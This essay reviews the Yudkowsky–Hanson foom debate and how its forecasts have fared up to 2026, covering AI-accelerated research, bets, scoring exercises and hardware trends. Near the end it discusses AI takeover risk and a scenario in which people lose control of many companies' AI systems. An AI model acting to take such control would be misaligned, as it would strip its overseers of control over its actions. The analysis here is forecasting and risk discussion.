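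If METR is right that AI now does much of the work of speeding up research, the argument has returned to the feedback loop that Yudkowsky set aside in 2017. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help researchers must be getting for a doubled pace. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Ability grows through more training compute and through better methods. If the two had contributed equally, and compute keeps growing as before, then methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If methods had contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allowed a range of two to three.
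2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate goes with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by 2² to 3², or four to nine times.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research moves faster, so holding the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra guessed about ten times in all.

Anthropic's staff informally reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's internal models. The agreement gives the calculation some support, but the second step depends on a simple model that weights labour and experiments equally, and Cotra called the result very uncertain.

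She went on to argue that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, emphasised that whether it compounds is a separate question. Better AI has to yield more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort when the number of chips is fixed, and that effort has to yield better AI. The process compounds only if each improvement in AI produces a larger one, which is the same condition as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile.

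Davidson thought METR's report was strong evidence about the first link, since a moderate gain in ability had brought a large gain in labour, but weaker evidence about the second. Some economists had expected a shortage of computers for experiments to cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra labour. A doubled pace rules out that extreme view, but the shortage could still slow progress later, which Davidson had always considered more plausible. He changed his mind only a little about the third link. He became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, and moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, though he thought this "still could go either way". He expected full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without any compounding.

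## Who changed their minds, and how the debate was later scored

Davidson said which steps of his argument he had changed his mind about because of METR's report, and by how much. Few people were that explicit about AlphaGo Zero in 2017. About nine people commented on Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay, two of them years later, and Hanson's reply drew 44 comments there. Yudkowsky had founded LessWrong, and many of its readers already knew his side of the argument. The commenters were a small, self-selected group, so their views are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general thought of the result.

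| Who | Direction of the change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Further from Hanson than he had been | Go programs improved faster than he had bet |
| Hanson | Almost none | DeepMind had found one more simple tool |
| Peter McCluskey | Towards Hanson, on why humans outdid chimpanzees | Joseph Henrich's book on social learning |
| gjm | None, on whether neural networks help at chess | AlphaZero had far more processing power than Stockfish |
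| A reader of Hanson's reply | Towards thinking that narrow programs could combine into a general one | Another reader's point that a program could choose among narrow tools |

Only Yudkowsky changed his mind because of Go. He wrote that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, since "reality held a more extreme position than I did". This supports his view only awkwardly, because his theory hadn't led him to expect such fast progress in Go, and someone who merely thought AI progress was hard to predict could have accepted the result just as easily. The lost bet is evidence against anyone who confidently expected slow progress in Go, but Hanson's claim had been about thinking in general since at least 2011.

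One of Hanson's readers complained of seeing no sign that he had changed his position since 2008, and so gave his reply no weight. This was a little unfair, because by 2011 Hanson had conceded that Lenat might have been collecting the wrong content for Cyc or storing it in the wrong format. Other commenters thought AlphaGo Zero should change people's minds. One counted it as a third or fourth success for neural networks and was starting to see a pattern. Another couldn't see how it could favour Hanson at all, though how much it favoured Yudkowsky was debatable.

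### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

In his 2021 conversations with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that he had come off better than Hanson in the foom debate "compared to the way that history went". He argued that AlphaGo and AlphaZero were surprising given Hanson's view, judging by what its supporters had said beforehand. In a discussion with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, he also cited GPT-3, which had a simpler architecture and a wider range than even he had told Hanson to expect.

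Christiano replied that if Yudkowsky's view predicted the world better, Yudkowsky should be able to win bets with it. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything to do with AI, science or technology, including benchmark scores, the revenue of self-driving cars and the size of AI laboratories. They had trouble finding questions on which their views clearly differed, and settled on one bet, on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

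Yudkowsky had given the outcome a probability of 16% and Christiano 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky by 2:1. Christiano had said in advance that the outcome would be mostly noise, and a single bet is weak evidence, but both men wrote down their probabilities before the event, which hardly anyone else in this debate did.

In spring 2022, forecasters on Metaculus moved their estimated arrival date for a weak form of AGI much earlier. Some of the change followed DeepMind's announcement of Gato, a single network that could both use language and play games. Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for moving so late in a direction they could have foreseen. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, objected that Yudkowsky had no scored forecasts of his own to compare with theirs. In the comments, a reader noted that LessWrong's register of bets listed two that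 Yudkowsky had lost and none that he had won. In one of them he had staked 1 against 20, so the bet could be worth making even if he expected to lose.

David Johnston, one of the forecasters, explained that he had doubted anybody would bother to combine those two abilities in one system, and that he moved his date from 2034 to 2026 when DeepMind did so. His account of changing his mind is more specific than any in the AlphaGo Zero threads.

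Yudkowsky answered that on 18 April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years, implying that it would fall again, and that it had fallen within a month. He counted this as a successful prediction and admitted that he had again understated his position. Eli Tyre, another reader, replied that if the forecast hadn't fallen, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question. Someone else pointed out that most forecasters would have expected a five-year drop at some point in three years, because the median fluctuates. It went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and later back to 2038. Tyre's objection seems decisive for scoring the prediction, whatever one thinks of Yudkowsky's judgement about AI.

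Christiano gave a mixed verdict on the foom debate in the same thread:

- Yudkowsky had clearly won on how optimistic to be about progress in AI.
- He had also done unusually well in expecting general methods to matter more than engineering for each domain.
- He had no clear advantage on foom itself, because AI had become an industry of billion-dollar projects.
- He had expected AI to pass quickly from mediocre to excellent human performance, and this was "faring poorly across domains".

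Over all the disagreements of 2008, Christiano still rated Yudkowsky's view above Hanson's.

Zack M. Davis, another commenter, pointed to a prediction of Hanson's that had plainly failed. Hanson had expected AIs that could use Cyc's hand-coded knowledge to be feasible "well before AIs that can parse and use random human writings". Language models instead learned from ordinary writing, without needing Cyc. Davis also warned against treating this sort of exercise as a forecasting record, since it's almost as easy to rationalise why events were less surprising under one's own view as it is to rationalise the view itself.

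Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, changed his mind about small teams. He had disputed Christiano's point about billion-dollar projects, estimating that OpenAI had about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at the time of GPT-3. He also argued that in software a team of ten often outperforms a team of a thousand. Christiano answered that GPT-2 was very far from taking over the world, and that it was getting harder for ten people to catch up. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names in OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as counterevidence and said he had been moving away from his hypothesis for about a year, though he still expected many small groups to stay within a year of the frontier.

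Also in 2022, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, wrote a critical review of Yudkowsky's forecasts across his career. He worried that newcomers to AI safety deferred to Yudkowsky without knowing the weaker parts of his record. He collected examples from old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and described them as cherry-picked. One was Yudkowsky's belief, in his late teens and early twenties, that nanotechnology was likely to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers, because his tendency towards dramatic and overconfident predictions at least offsets his long experience with the subject.

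Another safety researcher objected that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that this method rewards people who make no large claims because they have nothing to be wrong about. Garfinkel replied that an unusually original thinker can still give poorly calibrated probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel later acknowledged that he hadn't explained how he chose the examples in his post, had argued too little for its main conclusion, and might have to drop one of the cases. He still thought high confidence in a fast takeoff had been unreasonable in the early and mid-2000s, when its supporters hadn't yet dealt with many of the possible counterarguments. He didn't think Hanson had done well in the foom debate either. He thought Cyc looked like a dead end and Hanson had made too much of separate modules, but he found Hanson's general emphasis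 on computing power and content easier to defend.

### The debate book, prediction by prediction

The most systematic scoring is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. It covers only the 700-page book of the debate, which reduces the temptation to pick just a debater's best or worst moments. 1a3orn looked for predictions on which strong evidence had since arrived, and asked whether someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson would have been more surprised by that evidence.

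| Prediction, worded so that Yudkowsky agrees with it | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky |
| AI will come before whole-brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a small margin |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson |
| Improvements in one AI project won't help others much | Hanson |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson |
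| Human content is unimportant | Unclear |
| Simple architectures will work well across many domains | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but that weighting the topics differently could justify anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The margin on brain emulation is small because both men were very unsure when either technology would arrive.

Two of Hanson's three wins in the table rest on one forecast, that AI designs would standardize. Yudkowsky expected AIs to share neither knowledge nor improvements, in both cases because every project in 2008 had its own incompatible design. Even two AIs with the same design, he argued, would each form their own concept of an apple, and their thoughts about it would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new inventions come in many forms at first and then settle on a standard one, as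 cars did after an early period that included steam power, and that standard designs make sharing easier. AI did settle on neural networks, and largely on the transformer.

Several commenters thought 1a3orn had been too generous to Hanson on the exchange of learned knowledge. Engineers can merge two networks by averaging their parameters, but generally only if both were trained from the same starting point, which rules out most pairs of large language models. One reader said that companies mostly train new systems from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would predict. A common way to transfer knowledge is to train one model on another's written output, which is more like a person learning from a book than two minds merging. The verdict on sharing improvements is much better supported. A better way to build or train transformers helps with speech, images and text, and large-scale reinforcement learning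 apparently spread from one laboratory to its rivals within about a year.

On how much AI depends on human content, 1a3orn counted AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky and language models as stronger evidence for Hanson, but was unsure which kind of system would matter more for general intelligence. One commenter would have given the point to Hanson outright, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating people and game-playing programs had been the exception. Later results make that view harder to accept in full, since reinforcement learning has taken models beyond their human examples on tasks where a computer can check the answers.

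Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had argued for simple architectures in his debate with Hanson by pointing out that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can design cars anyway. 1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and didn't find the argument. Yudkowsky had made a related claim, that an AI with human-like ability at biology research would need a whole mind that could learn many other jobs. This claim is about breadth, and such a mind might still have a complicated design. He may have made the simplicity argument outside the book, but his memory of the debate was also incomplete in 2017, when he left computing power out of Hanson's position.

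1a3orn sided with Hanson's view that progress would come from many small insights rather than a few large ones, citing Altman's description of how GPT-4 improved on GPT-3. A commenter replied that the first system to reach a new level of ability is often full of hacks that its successors don't need, so a long list of changes doesn't prove that the changes were necessary.

After rereading the book, one reader reached the opposite overall verdict. Yudkowsky had been badly wrong to dismiss large, simple neural networks, this reader thought, but his other arguments could be repaired, while Hanson's position was hard to defend. Another commenter was harsher on both men, and suggested that a prediction may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting if people still disagree about how it turned out after the date has passed.

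### "Centuries" and the desktop computer

Two of their forecasts are specific enough to check against progress up to 2026. In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson wrote that at past rates of progress human-level AI might take centuries. As he had explained in *AI Progress Estimate*, the figure came from asking a few researchers at an AI conference how far their fields had come towards human-level ability in twenty years. They roughly agreed with his own guess of 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

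The projection depends on the pace staying constant. Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years, or half a percentage point a year. At that pace it needs another 180 years to finish. If the pace doubles every ten years, it needs about 38.

The sample was also small and informal. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one of the researchers Hanson asked had noticed any acceleration. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* includes later answers and reports that 44% of those who answered had noticed acceleration, against 67% in a larger 2016 survey. Applying Hanson's method to his own respondents gives 372 years to human-level AI, while the larger survey gives 36. This tenfold difference suggests that experts could not answer the question reliably.

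In 2022, Christiano checked one of the original estimates. The researcher Melanie Mitchell had told Hanson that her field, analogical reasoning, had come 5% of the way to human level in twenty years. One of its standard problems asks how a string of letters should change, given how another string changed. Christiano tried ten randomly chosen puzzles of this kind on OpenAI's model, and it got nine right. He called Hanson's method "crazy", but success at letter puzzles doesn't amount to human-level analogy in general.

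Hanson's figures imply that between 2012 and 2026 AI should have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance, which is very hard to reconcile with what happened. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Although he still unloads his own dishwasher, Aaronson concluded that a few weeks of news from 2026 would have looked in 2006 like the beginning of the Singularity, a runaway transformation by AI.

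Only the dishwasher example still supports Hanson's point, which was about progress averaged over all the tasks in an economy. AI has advanced very unevenly across those tasks. His sentence was also conditional, so it is strictly true that AGI might have taken centuries at the old rate. But it failed as a guide to the future, because it gave readers no reason to expect the rate to change so soon.

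Yudkowsky's forecast about hardware went wrong in the other direction. In the debate book he roughly estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, and that a superintelligence designing such a mind could probably fit it on something much smaller. He expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", though he didn't rule out a large agency with a huge amount of hardware developing it first.

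The large agencies did get there first. 1a3orn dates the change to AlexNet in 2012, whose designers trained it on graphics processors, which let them make it far bigger than would otherwise have been practical. 1a3orn also notes that the computing power used in training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. The growth hasn't stopped. The material for 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes an Epoch AI finding that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold per year.

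Some of 1a3orn's readers distinguished training a model from running it. One noted that good language models can now run on a laptop, and took this as a small point for Yudkowsky. Someone replied that the models that fit on a laptop were much less capable than the best ones and couldn't go on learning there. AlphaGo Zero is a neat example of the distinction. A good desktop in 2008 could do perhaps 50 billion operations per second:

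- Repeating the 40-day training run would have taken it 3 × 10²³ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁰) = 6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 190,000 years.
- Evaluating one position with the finished network takes about 33 billion operations, so the same desktop could have done it in a second or so.

Without search, that network was only slightly weaker than the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. So a computer from 2008 could have played Go at about professional level with the right 46 million parameters. For Go, Yudkowsky was right that a finished skill can take little computation to run. But finding those parameters took a huge amount of computation, and a foom in a basement would require finding the right parameters too.

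Yudkowsky has since attributed the projects' expense to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers" rather than to a basic fact about computer science. On this account, a cleverer designer could still build such AI with very little hardware, and Byrnes makes a similar argument from the brain. Nobody has refuted this, but Yudkowsky's original claim was wrong as a forecast of how people would build AI and survives only as a statement about what is possible.

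### Where they stand now

Hanson hasn't adopted the idea of foom. He opened *Foom update*, in May 2022, by arguing that people usually wait for concrete examples of a new thing before working out how to control it, because control depends on details. Someone in the year 1000, for example, couldn't have done much useful thinking about how to control cars. In a later summary of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected the world economy to enter a transition "sometime in the next few centuries". It would last about a decade, after which output might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. He said essentially the same thing in 2011, describing very fast growth, but across the whole economy.

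1a3orn put Hanson's probability of "AI doom" below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%. A commenter corrected the first figure, saying Hanson had put the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%. Hanson and Yudkowsky seem to mean different things by "doom", since Hanson can regard some futures in which AIs replace people as good.

MIRI was still citing Go in 2025, and Yudkowsky has not withdrawn the argument he made from AlphaGo Zero. Many people now share much of his outlook. According to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, people who work on AI and AI safety now commonly believe that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Williams separates the direction of each claim from its speed and scale, so a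 reader can accept one without the other. None of the claims requires a single project to outgrow everyone else, the scenario Hanson disputed in 2008.

In November 2026 Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. That is a view about risk, and it doesn't by itself show that he had adopted Yudkowsky's view of takeoff speed. In 2022 Christiano already expected something close to Yudkowsky's explosive growth, but over years instead of months, with enormous amounts of computing power and a large part of the economy involved. He had also argued that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, progress will at first continue at about the same pace as just before. If progress is already very fast by then, a takeoff that is gradual in his sense could still be over in a few years, and people could lose control of many companies' systems without any single system having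 gone foom.
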